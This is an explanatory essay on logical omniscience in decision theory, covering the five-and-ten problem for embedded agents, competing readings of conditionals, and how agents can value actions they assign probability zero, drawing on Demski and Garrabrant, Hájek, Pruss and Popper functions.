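# Logical omniscience and zero-probability actions in decision theory

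## What is a logically omniscient agent, and why would it know its own choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, ought to choose among its available actions, given what it believes and wants. The usual advice is to work out what each action would lead to and take the one with the best result. Most versions of the theory idealise the agent by assuming that its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which makes it certain of every truth of logic. Philosophers call such an agent logically omniscient.

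The idealisation is harmless for many purposes, but it becomes awkward when the agent has beliefs about itself. A program that knows its own code and everything that follows from it knows what it will do before it has compared its options. It assigns probability one to that action and zero to every other, and must then compare an action it is certain to take with actions it regards as impossible.

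### Five dollars or ten

In the standard example, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, but not both, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this the five-and-ten problem and trace it to work by Benja Fallenstein in 2013. Everyone in the literature agrees that the agent should take the $10, although logicians have described formal agents that want money and provably take the $5. The example is interesting because, to reach the right answer, the agent has to think something like "the ten would leave me with $10, and the five would leave me with $5", and half of that thought concerns an action that never happens.

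Whether this is hard depends on whether the agent is part of its own problem. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he treats as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and any uncertainty he has is about which game he is playing, not how a given game would respond to given button presses. So Alexei is logically omniscient about games. But he is not in the game, so even complete knowledge of it doesn't let him predict which button he will press. He can work out the score for each button and press the one that scores highest. In symbols, he picks the action a that maximizes f(a), where f is the game.

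AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is the same kind of agent as Alexei. It considers every computable environment it might be facing and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across them. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains it.

Emmy, the other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and her action is one more fact about it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her embedded. Emmy has no separate function f to give an input to, because the environment already contains her and therefore the input. Alexei can easily choose between the two bills. If Emmy faced the same choice with Alexei's command of logic, she could, in principle, work out which bill she takes in the same way that she works out anything else about her surroundings.

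### Certainty about logic

To see why an ideal believer would have that command of logic, start with a set of possibilities, each a complete and consistent way for things to be. A statement is true in some of them and false in the others. Its probability is the weight of the possibilities in which it is true, and the weights obey three rules, the probability axioms:

1. No weight is negative.
2. All the possibilities together weigh 1.
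3. If two statements are never true together, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Degrees of belief that obey these rules are called coherent. A logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", holds in every possibility, so by rule 2 it has probability 1. A contradiction holds in no possibility. If a logical truth is joined to a contradiction with "or", the result is still a logical truth, so it also has probability 1. By rule 3, its probability equals 1 plus the probability of the contradiction, so the contradiction must have probability 0.

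Now suppose that A entails B. Every possibility in which A holds is one in which B holds, so B's possibilities divide into those with A and those without it:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

A coherent agent is never less sure of a consequence than of the statement that entails it. In particular, if the agent is certain of some axioms, it is certain of every theorem that follows from them, however long the shortest proof may be. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and finitely many certainties are jointly certain. (Below certainty the guarantee weakens with each extra premise: two premises at 0.9 each ensure only 0.8 for a conclusion that needs both.)

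Jaakko Hintikka reached the same conclusion through the logic of knowledge in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. On his account, a person knows a statement when it is true in every possible world compatible with the person's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see and has no information about a dog that never barks. Two worlds are compatible with her information, one with the hen and the dog and one with only the hen. Zoe knows there is a hen because it is in both worlds, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

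But every theorem of logic is also true in both worlds, so Zoe knows all of them, even those that would take her a lifetime to prove. If p is true in all of Zoe's worlds and p entails q, then q is true in all of them too, so she knows q whenever she knows p. Knowledge in this model is therefore closed under logical consequence, and an agent whose knowledge is closed in this way is called logically omniscient.

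Hintikka recognized that nobody uses "know" this way. A person who knows that p, he wrote, "may fail to see that p entails q". He first responded by treating the formal system as an account of what someone's knowledge commits them to, whether or not they have noticed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* rates a more modest principle as more plausible: a person who knows p, and also knows that p entails q, knows q. This principle alone does not make anyone omniscient, since a person may not know that p entails q. In Hintikka's models, though, the agent is still logically omniscient, because an entailment is a logical truth that holds in all the worlds, so the agent knows it too.

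### A bet on a digit of pi

The best-known example of how strange this is comes from *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) by the statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build that theory. A person has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize was worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without falling into paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the same difficulty affects every logical consequence of everything the person knows.

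*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the statement s that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If s is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "if 1 + 1 = 2, then s" is a theorem. A coherent agent must therefore be at least as sure of s as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If s is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so s gets probability 0. Most people who had not done the calculation would say about 10 per cent, because there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them, but that answer is incoherent whatever the digit is.

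The betting argument for coherence has the same result. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for the probability axioms by showing that a bettor who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if s is true. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket if the digit is a 7, and makes 90 cents; otherwise the bookmaker sells it and keeps the 10 cents. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the agent does not, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe.

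Savage's case is a serious objection to coherence as a standard for people, because thinking takes them time and money. It is a much weaker objection to describing the agent in the five-and-ten problem as coherent, because that agent needs no time or money to work out logical consequences.

A logically omniscient agent can still be uncertain about facts that logic does not settle. Suppose a coin landed tails. The statement "the coin landed heads" is false but logically consistent, so a coherent agent that has not seen the coin may give it probability 0.5, or even 0.99. The probability axioms alone require a statement to have probability zero only when it is logically false.

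Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. They may not know the input, perhaps because it came from a coin toss they did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and they have to look at the coin to resolve it, because thinking won't help. Or they may know the input but not have worked out what the algorithm does with it, as when it calculates whether some remote digit of pi is odd or even. This is logical uncertainty, which they can resolve just by thinking. A coherent agent can have any amount of empirical uncertainty but no logical uncertainty.

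It matters whether "the agent takes the $5" is more like a claim about a coin flip or about a digit of pi. If the agent is a program and its input is known, its action is the output of a known computation, like a digit of pi. People ordinarily treat their own future actions like the coin flip, as things that could go either way.

### From the program to the action

To make this precise, we need a formal theory in which we can state claims about programs. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. They cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. "PA proves s" means that s can be derived from these axioms in finitely many steps.

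PA is a theory about numbers, and numbers can encode computations. The state of a computer at a given moment is a string of symbols, which a number can encode. A complete run is a list of such states, which a single number can also encode. The statement "this program, on this input, returns 10" then becomes the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a run that starts from this input, obeys the program's rules at every step and ends with 10. More generally, every computable function is representable in any theory that extends Q, a weak fragment of arithmetic contained in PA (Norrish 2025, *Computability and Incompleteness*, lecture slides). Representable means that whenever the function takes n to m, the theory proves that it does, and proves that it takes n to nothing else.

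A() is the value the agent's program returns, which is 5 if it takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. Suppose it in fact returns 10. The argument from omniscience to self-knowledge goes as follows.

1. The agent knows its own program and the input that the program has received.
2. The program halts after some finite number of steps and returns 10.
3. A number encodes the record of those steps, and PA is strong enough to verify each of them, so PA proves "A() = 10".
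4. PA also proves that the program returns only one value, so it proves "A() is not 5".
5. The agent has coherent probabilities and is certain of PA's axioms, so P(A() = 10) = 1 and P(A() = 5) = 0.

If the program had returned 5, the same steps would have led the agent to assign probability 1 to taking the five and 0 to taking the ten. The argument holds whether or not the choice is sensible. The agent assigns probability 0 to taking whichever bill it leaves on the table, just as it does to "1 + 1 = 3".

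Step 3 holds even though Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that PA leaves some questions of arithmetic open. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derive the best-known example, that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Consider a program that searches all of PA's proofs for a contradiction and halts when it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. An agent that was certain only of PA's theorems could therefore be unsure whether the program halts. But when a program does halt, PA can prove it, because the run leaves a finite record that can be checked step by step. Certainty about PA's theorems is therefore enough for an agent to know what it will do, even though it falls short of certainty about all arithmetical truths.

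The premises are more open to attack than the logic. The first is that the agent knows its own program, which is routine for software. A program can contain a full description of its own code through a technique called quining, which Demski and Garrabrant use to let their example agent and its environment refer to each other. People have no comparable technique. The agent must also know its input. If part of the input is a coin toss that the agent has not observed, the agent is unsure of its action in the ordinary empirical way, as it is if its program draws on a source of randomness while running. The program also has to halt, although an agent that deliberated for ever would never take either bill.

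A less obvious assumption is that the agent is certain its hardware does what the program tells it to do. It needs this certainty to get from "A() = 10", which is about the program's output, to "I take the ten", which is about a physical event. Suppose the agent allows a one-in-a-million chance that its arm slips and grabs the wrong bill. Then P(A() = 5) is still exactly zero, but the probability that the agent ends up holding the five is positive. Theorists who discuss the five-and-ten problem usually ignore slips and treat the output as the action.

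### A believer that no program can be

A deeper complication concerns step 5. The argument describes the agent as an ordinary program with coherent probabilities over all of arithmetic, but no ordinary program can compute such probabilities.

Suppose a program C takes any sentence of arithmetic and returns a probability, and that these probabilities are coherent and assign 1 to every theorem of PA. Let D be a program that calls C to get the probability that D returns 5. D returns 10 if that probability is above one half, and 5 otherwise. D halts, so PA proves which value it returns, and C must give that value probability 1. But if D returns 5, then C's answer was 1, so D should have returned 10. If D returns 10, then C's answer was 0, so D should have returned 5. Both cases are contradictory, so C cannot exist. The same argument rules out a version of C that is only accurate to within a quarter.

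An agent that really consults coherent probabilities about arithmetic therefore needs what logicians call an oracle, a black box that gives answers no program could compute. Step 3 then no longer applies as it stands, because the representability result covers ordinary programs, and an agent with an oracle isn't one.

One way to repair the argument is to extend the axioms with true statements about the oracle's answers, so that the agent's run is again a finite record that a proof can check. The theorist must then also assume that the agent's beliefs about itself are compatible with its rule for acting on them, and the example of D shows that this fails for a sufficiently contrary rule. Another way is to keep the agent an ordinary program and let it know less. Demski and Garrabrant's own example is such an agent, which searches for proofs about its actions for a limited time and then acts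 on what it has found.

The complication is real, but less damaging than it might seem. Trouble over the $5 and the $10 requires only that the agent be certain of one sentence, the one stating which bill it takes, not that it know every digit of pi. The argument against C does not rule out a program that is certain of that sentence.

### Why theorists idealise

Researchers study logically omniscient agents, which could never exist, partly because idealised agents have been useful before. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the theory of sequence prediction that Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s. The theory assumes logical omniscience and describes a predictor that no computer can run. It still gives a precise definition of predicting well, and researchers can measure workable methods against it.

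Logic also suits the subject. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Löb's theorem reproduces an introduction by Patrick LaVictoire, which explains why an institute concerned with artificial intelligence kept citing a 1955 result about provability. He says the theorem shows in a basic form the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe, and that it is useful when researchers want clean proofs about model problems. The choice between two bills is such a problem. It has no uncertainty about the payoffs, no other players and no dispute about the right answer, so if an agent gets it wrong, there are few possible explanations.

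If an agent that already knows every theorem cannot rank the two bills, the fault lies in its method of ranking them. When an agent with limited time takes the $5, the natural explanation is instead that it did not think for long enough, which a faster computer could fix.

One objection to this idealisation is that it leaves out most real reasoning. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015) on logical uncertainty, describe a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but does not know what the program outputs. They add that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind and that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of it. Such a reasoner could read all of its own code and still not know which bill it would take. Several theories now give up omniscience in this way, but they help with the two bills only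 if the agent is still unsure of its action when it compares the bills.

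## What follows from an action that has probability zero?

Suppose the agent knows that its program returns 5 and gives probability zero to taking the ten. To check whether the five is the better choice, it has to finish the sentence "if I take the ten, then...". How it can finish the sentence depends on what "if" means, and there are at least three candidates. Below, B stands for "the agent takes the ten" and C for a possible consequence, such as "the agent gets $0".

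### "If" in logic

Gottlob Frege built his logic of 1879 on a simple conditional, now called the material conditional, which textbooks still teach. "B implies C" is false when B is true and C is false, and true in every other case, so it means the same as "not B, or C".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a good argument for the material conditional. A bag holds two balls, and all you know about their colours is that at least one is red. You can conclude that if the first ball isn't red, the second one is. You have ruled out only the case in which neither is red, which is the one case that would make the material conditional false. The material conditional also works well enough in mathematics. Peano arithmetic uses it, and so does any agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic.

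But our agent does not take the ten, so "not B" is true, and "not B, or C" is true whatever C is. The agent is therefore certain of all of these:

- If I take the ten, I get $10.
- If I take the ten, I get $0.
- If I take the ten, I get a million dollars.

These statements don't contradict each other, because together they entail only that the agent doesn't take the ten, which it already knew. They are also theorems of PA, because PA proves "A() is not 10" and each of them follows from that.

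The underlying rule is the principle of explosion: from a contradiction, everything follows. Here is how it works in this case.

1. The agent knows that B is false.
2. It supposes, for the sake of argument, that B is true.
3. Then "B or C" is true, because its first half is.
4. But B is false, by step 1, so the true half must be C.

These steps work for any C. Once the agent has derived C from the supposition B, it may drop the supposition and still conclude "B implies C". It never believes a contradiction, because the contradiction arises only under the supposition, and it does not expect to receive a million dollars.

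Philosophers have long known that this is a strange account of "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, Hugh MacColl pointed out in 1908 that on this account, for any man called John, either his being a physician implies that he has red hair, or his having red hair implies that he is a physician.

Defenders of the material conditional reply that it hardly matters how their theory treats a conditional whose "if" clause is known to be false. If you know for sure that Harry didn't do it, they argue, you have no use for thoughts that begin "if Harry did it". That may be true for a detective who has cleared a suspect, but an agent choosing between two bills needs a view about what would happen if it took the ten before it can reject that option.

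Another defence, from the philosopher Paul Grice, is that such conditionals are true but misleading to say. In the same way, someone who knows that John is in the pub speaks truly but unhelpfully in saying that he is in the pub or the library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trouble arises in what people believe, before they say anything. The objection is even stronger for our agent, which has no audience to mislead and acts on what it believes.

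### "If" as conditional probability

Frank Ramsey proposed a different account in 1929. Two people who argue about "if p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and then ask how likely q is. The usual formula for the result is

P(C|B) = P(B and C) / P(B).

This gives the right answers for an agent that is still undecided. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to taking the ten and is sure that the ten would bring $10. Then "I take the ten and get $10" also has probability 0.5, so the conditional probability of getting $10 if it takes the ten is 0.5/0.5 = 1. "I take the ten and get $0" has probability 0, so the conditional probability of getting $0 is 0/0.5 = 0.

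Ramsey, however, was describing people who are "both in doubt as to p", and our agent has no doubt, because it gives B probability zero. "B and C" then has probability zero too, and the formula becomes 0/0. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent hits a divide-by-zero error when it tries to calculate the expected utility of an action it knows it won't take. The fraction has no definite value because a conditional probability x has to satisfy x × P(B) = P(B and C), and when both probabilities are zero, every x does.

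Evidential decision theory uses these conditional probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected utility. It multiplies the value of each outcome by the outcome's probability given the action, then adds up the results. Taking the five has an expected utility of $5. The expected utility of taking the ten is undefined, so the two actions can't be compared. A real program would stop here unless its programmer had supplied a default value for 0/0, in which case the default would determine the choice.

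In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argues that the formula fails even when the answer is obvious. The probability of taking the ten, given that one takes the ten, should surely be 1, but the formula also gives 0/0 here. He concludes that the ratio does not define conditional probability, and that theorists should start from conditional probability instead of deriving it from unconditional probabilities. Whether that helps with the two bills depends on where the conditional probabilities for the zero-probability action come from.

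### "If" as what would happen

Most people who think about the ten mean that if they took it, they would have $10, which neither formula expresses. This is a different kind of conditional, as a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams shows. Nearly everyone accepts "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but you can accept that and still reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". You can also use the second kind when you are certain that the "if" part is false. If you are sure that Ann is in Paris, "if Ann is not in Paris" is of little use to you, but you can still think about what would have happened if she had not been there.

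So the third reading looks like the one the agent wants, but it is hard to explain what makes such a claim true. For example, someone might say "if you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" to a person who then doesn't touch it. On Robert Stalnaker's account, the claim is true if the person gets a shock in a possible situation where they touch the wire and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. They do get a shock there if the wire is live and they aren't insulated.

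There is such a situation for the wire, but not for the agent. The agent's program returns 5 as a matter of arithmetic, so no consistent situation has that same program returning 10. The action follows from the program, so we can't change the action while keeping everything else fixed, including the rule that the agent gets whichever bill it takes. We would also have to change the program or the arithmetic.

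An informal argument in LessWrong's *5-and-10*, a wiki article, shows how much depends on what stays fixed. The agent says to itself: suppose I take the five. I always go for the most money, so five dollars must be more than ten. Therefore I should take the five. The supposition, the agent's opinion of itself and the fact that ten is more than five cannot all be true, and the argument gives up the fact about numbers. A sensible person would give up the flattering opinion instead, and conclude that taking the five would have been a mistake. (The argument is also a poor reason to prefer the five, since supposing that one takes the ten supports the ten in the same way.)

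The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals covers several theories of what to keep fixed, based on similarity between situations, sets of premises, conditional probabilities and causal models. All of them have trouble when the "if" clause is impossible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls these conditionals "counterpossibles" and argues that embedded agents need a decision theory built on them. Under the third reading, the agent asks the right question but can't calculate the answer without a theory of counterpossibles.

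### Zero is not the same as false

"B is false" and "B has probability zero" are not equivalent, though informal accounts of the five-and-ten problem sometimes treat them as if they were. The difference affects which reading of "if" fails.

A false statement can have a probability above zero, as the unseen coin showed, and a true statement can have probability zero. For example, an infinitely fine dart might land somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, with every point equally likely. If each point had a probability of one in a million, any million and one of them would have a total probability above 1, which the axioms forbid. The same problem arises for any other positive number, so each point has probability zero. Yet the dart lands on one of them. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* says that, on the standard theory, events with probability zero "occur all the time".

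The table compares three cases. In the first, two fair coins have landed tails, but no one has seen them. In the second, the dart has just landed on the point 1/4.

| B | C | Is B true? | P(B) | Is "B implies C" true? | P(B implies C) | P(C given B), by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin landed heads | Second coin landed heads | No | 1/2 | Yes | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Dart lands on 1/4 | Dart lands on 3/4 | Yes | 0 | No | 1 | undefined |
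| Agent takes the ten | Agent gets a million dollars | No | 0 | Yes | 1 | undefined |

If B is false, the material conditional "B implies C" is true, but that doesn't make anyone certain of it. If B has probability zero, the conditional has probability 1 but can still be false, as in the second row, where the dart lands on 1/4 and not on 3/4. The ratio formula fails exactly when P(B) is zero, whether or not B is true. When both go wrong, the material conditional makes every consequence of the ten certain, while the ratio formula leaves the probability of every consequence undefined.

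A conditional question can still make sense when its condition has probability zero. Hájek asks how likely the dart is to have hit 1/4, given that it hit either 1/4 or 3/4. The answer is surely one half, although the formula again gives 0/0. In another example, which he takes from Émile Borel, someone picks a random point on a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that the point lies on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is one half, even though the equator has no area and so has probability zero. Symmetry gives the answer in both cases, but there is nothing comparable for the two bills.

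Some philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, have wanted to reserve probability zero for impossible events, a condition called regularity. This would handle the dart example if we allowed positive probabilities smaller than any ordinary fraction. But it would not help the agent, because even a regular agent has to give probability zero to "A() = 10", which is impossible given the agent's program.

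### A chance of one in a hundred

The material conditional is a bad guide to action even when nothing has probability zero. "B implies C" fails only when B is true and C is not, so

P(B implies C) = 1 − P(B and not C).

"B and not C" can't be more probable than B. It follows that

P(B implies C) ≥ 1 − P(B).

If the agent thinks it has a 1 percent chance of taking the ten, then every statement of the form "if I take the ten, I get X", read this way, is at least 99 percent probable. This is true whether X is $0 or a million dollars.

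An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much the results of the two formulas can differ. Someone is 90 per cent sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she would decline one. As a conditional probability, "if they offer her the job, she'll decline" gets 10 per cent. As a material conditional it gets 91 per cent, nearly all of it from the chance that there will be no offer. People who reasoned with the material conditional couldn't tell plausible conditionals from absurd ones whenever the "if" clause was unlikely.

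An agent that weights outcomes by the probabilities of material conditionals can greatly overvalue an action. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of taking the ten and is sure that the ten brings exactly $10. The conditional probabilities of getting $0, $10 and $1 million are then 0, 1 and 0, so the expected value is $10. The corresponding material conditionals have probabilities of 0.99, 1 and 0.99. These add up to 2.98, even though the three outcomes are mutually exclusive, and an agent that used them as weights would value the ten at $990,010.

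Conditional probability gives the right answer even when the action's probability is one in a billion, and fails only at exactly zero, at least for an agent whose beliefs about the bills are sound. The material conditional gets steadily worse as the action becomes less likely, and at zero it no longer distinguishes between consequences.

### Too low or too high

When taking the ten has probability zero, an agent that relies on material conditionals has equally good grounds for "the ten leads to $0" and "the ten leads to a million dollars". The agent's selection procedure determines which one it acts on, and the two mistakes have very different results.

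The optimistic mistake is known on LessWrong as the heavy ghost problem. Here the agent expects to reject the five-dollar bill. It looks at every statement of the form "I do X implies my utility is y", finds the X with the highest y, and does X. It reasons that ten dollars is more than five, so it will never take the five. "I take the five" is therefore false and implies any utility, however large, so the agent takes the five.

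But if it takes the five, it was wrong to be certain that it wouldn't. No logically omniscient agent with correct beliefs about itself can follow this rule. Whichever bill the agent takes, it assigns probability zero to taking the other. Taking the other bill then implies getting a million dollars, so the rule requires the agent to take that one instead. The rule resembles the program D, which obtains a prediction of its own output and does the opposite.

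A program that searches for proofs in PA is safe from this trap, provided PA is consistent. If the program returns 5, PA proves that it does, so PA can't also prove that it doesn't. The danger is greater for an agent that takes a shortcut, such as assuming that it always chooses well. Similarly, according to LessWrong, whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself.

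The pessimistic mistake involves no such conflict. The agent is certain that it will take the five, and it acts on "the ten leads to $0". Since $5 is more than $0, it takes the five. Its certainty was correct, and "the ten leads to $0" is true as a material conditional, so the agent gets $5 less than it could have without believing anything false.

The agent would still take the five if it assigned the ten any other value below $5 instead of $0. Any value above $5, including the correct one, would lead it to take the ten, contradicting its certainty that it won't. An agent that takes the ten can have equally mistaken beliefs about the five, but it loses no money because of them. Both patterns are stable, and consistency alone doesn't favour the better one. Löb's theorem explains how a program can end up in the worse pattern. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* studies agents for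 which the order of their search for proofs matters.

People make a version of the pessimistic mistake too. Someone who is sure that a restaurant is terrible never eats there and never finds out otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same loss of feedback. Once a bad-looking conditional leads the agent to avoid an action, there may be nothing left to correct the conditional. But the diner can listen to a friend who liked the food, whereas the agent could watch a hundred other people take the ten and get $10 each and still assign probability 1 to "if I take the ten, I get $0". Ordinary updating on evidence never raises a probability from zero, so an agent that learns only this way stays certain that it won't take the ten, and therefore stays certain of the conditional.

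## How can an agent value an option it is certain to reject?

An agent can assign probability zero to one of its options without knowing its own program. Knowing that it always chooses well may be enough.

In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory, the value of an action A is

V(A) = Σ U(O and A) × P(O|A).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O and A) measures how much the agent would like to do A and get O. Alexander Pruss, in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* (2026), applies this to a coin toss that will pay him $5 on heads and $1 on tails. Before the toss he can leave the coin fair or load it so that it has a 3/4 chance of landing tails:

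V(fair) = 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $1 = $3

V(load) = 1/4 × $5 + 3/4 × $1 = $2

So he leaves the coin fair. But suppose he is perfectly rational and knows it. Since a perfectly rational agent has to leave the coin fair, he is certain that he won't load it, and P(load) = 0. The probability of heads given loading is then 0/0, so V(load) is undefined. He can no longer make the comparison that justified leaving the coin fair.

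His certainty depended on that comparison, so he loses that certainty too. If he can't compare the options, nothing guarantees that he will leave the coin fair. Loading it then has a positive probability again, V(load) is $2 again, and his reasoning starts over.

One reader of Pruss's post replied that the 1/4 and the 3/4 were never in doubt, because they are part of the description of the problem, and that the agent should keep P(load) = 0 out of the calculation until it has decided. A sensible person would surely do this, but a logically omniscient agent that knows it is rational is certain of its choice from the start, so it is never undecided. And if the agent calculates conditional probabilities with the ratio formula, it can't use the 1/4 directly, so the reply works only if the 1/4 doesn't come from that formula.

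### Real agents make mistakes

Pruss at first thought the problem was minor, because nobody is perfectly rational. There is always some chance that he will make a mistake and load the coin, so P(load) is positive and V(load) is $2. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (2026), he gives two reasons why this answer doesn't satisfy him.

Pruss's first example is a choice between a donut and a year of torture. Even a very imperfect person might claim to have no chance of choosing the torture, and then its expected utility is undefined. Pruss isn't sure that this is a good objection. Someone can always reply that the chance is tiny but not zero, which is all the formula needs. I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information gives him a better objection.

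Good's theorem is usually taken to mean that free information never makes a rational agent's choices worse, on average. Suppose the agent could find out which of several facts e is true before it acts. If it acts now, it has to pick one action for all cases. If it waits, it can pick the best action for each case:

Σ P(e) × max V(a given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × V(a given e).

The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that chooses separately in each case is free to choose the same action every time. (The information must cost nothing, and the facts must not depend on what the agent does.)

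For example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone has secretly swapped Pruss's prizes, so that tails pays $5 and heads pays $1. The fair coin is still worth $3. The loaded coin is worth $2 without the swap and $4 with it, so it is also worth $3 on average. If Pruss first learns whether the prizes were swapped, he can load the coin if they were and leave it fair if they weren't. This is worth $3.50 on average, so the information is worth 50 cents to him.

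Someone who panics when told anything, and does the opposite of what they should, would load the coin when there is no swap and leave it fair when there is one. They would average $2.50 and be better off not knowing. So the usual reading of the theorem holds only for an agent that is sure to choose well, and such an agent has to compare each choice with one it gives probability zero. The inequality is still mathematically true, but real agents' mistakes don't explain how the perfectly rational agent in the theorem chooses.

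### Starting with conditional probabilities

One repair is to stop calculating conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assigns a number P(A|B) directly to each pair of statements. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, lists the conditions that it has to satisfy:

1. At least one conditional probability is not 1.
2. P(A|A) = 1.
3. The order of the statements in an "and" makes no difference, on either side of the bar.
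4. P(A|B) + P(not A|B) = 1, unless every statement has probability 1 given B.
5. P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).

The unconditional probability of a statement is its probability given a logical truth. If C is a logical truth, condition 5 becomes P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B), which gives the ratio formula whenever P(B) is positive. When P(B) is zero, both sides are zero, and this equation doesn't constrain P(A|B). So Pruss can be certain that he won't load the coin and still have P(heads|load) = 1/4. V(load) is then $2, and he can compare his options.

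Hájek argues that people have conditional probabilities like this already. If you learn that a die landed on an odd number, you give probability zero to its having landed on an even one. But you can still say how likely an even number is, given that the number is even. Similarly, the chance of heads given a fair toss is one half, whether or not anyone is going to toss the coin. This is persuasive for Pruss's example too. He gets the 1/4 from knowing what loading does to a coin, not from any opinion about how likely he is to do it. (Some philosophers whom Hájek cites go further and say that people should not assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating.)

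Popper functions allow too much, because their values for zero-probability conditions have no logical connection with the unconditional probabilities (Pruss 2015, *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*). You can take those values from one Popper function and everything else from another, and the result is a Popper function. So a coherent agent could still make the pessimistic mistake, with P(five) = 1 and P($0|ten) = 1. A Popper function allows the agent to have the right opinion about the ten, but the agent has to get that opinion from elsewhere.

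Pruss (2013) raises a more technical worry about Popper functions. He considers a random point in a square and asks for probabilities that stay the same when the whole square shifts, with anything that leaves one side reappearing on the other. Under this requirement, every statement has probability 1 given that the point lies on any particular line segment. He concludes that Popper functions don't help much with zero-probability conditions of this kind. This is a problem for a general theory of conditional probability, but a choice between two actions has no such symmetry to preserve.

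### When the rejected action is a contradiction

*Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change* (Makinson 2011) compares several theories by how they treat consistent statements with probability zero, which it calls the "critical zone". Carnap's regularity condition leaves the zone empty. Popper's axioms leave open how to treat these statements. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's 1940 system requires ordinary probabilities given any consistent condition, even one with probability zero. In Makinson's formulation, all of these systems give every statement probability 1 given a contradiction.

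*Applying Popper's Probability* (Whiting 2014) derives this from Popper's axioms. Given "B and not B", B and "not B" each have probability 1. These probabilities add up to 2, so the first half of condition 4 fails and the exception has to apply. Every statement then has probability 1 given "B and not B".

Suppose loading the coin were contradictory, not just something Pruss is sure he won't do. Then heads and tails would both have probability 1 given loading, and V(load) would be $5 + $1 = $6, twice the value of the fair coin. An agent that used this number would load the coin despite being certain that it won't.

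Whiting thinks the problem is wider than this. He adds an axiom that treats every zero-probability condition like a contradiction, and finds that a random point on the equator is certain to be in the western hemisphere and certain to be in the eastern. But Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's system rules out this axiom. Popper functions do work for actions in the critical zone.

When the agent's program returns 5, "A() = 10" contradicts Peano arithmetic but not pure logic. Whether taking the ten is in the critical zone therefore depends on whether the agent holds arithmetic fixed when it supposes that it takes the ten.

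Makinson compares conditioning with theories of belief change. An agent can add a new belief and keep all its old ones, but if they conflict, every statement follows. Alternatively, it can first give up some old beliefs to make room. Conditioning on a statement in the critical zone is like the second method. So if the agent could give up an axiom of arithmetic for the sake of argument, it could have ordinary probabilities given "A() = 10". Morgan, in *Probability, Rational Belief, and Belief Change*, claims that this is a general advantage of conditional probabilities, which, unlike unconditional ones, can distinguish what is simply true from what is necessarily true.

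But PA proves that A() is not 10, so if A() is 10, at least one of the axioms used in the proof must be false. The agent needs to know which one, and whether 10 is still greater than 5 without it. If the agent instead keeps all the axioms, assuming that A() is 10 leads to a contradiction, and every consequence has probability 1.

### More than one level of belief

Economists also have reason to care about events with probability zero. In a game, a player may avoid a move because of what would happen next, even though everyone is certain that the player won't make it. Standard expected utility theory treats all actions after such a move as equally good, so it can't be used to choose between them.

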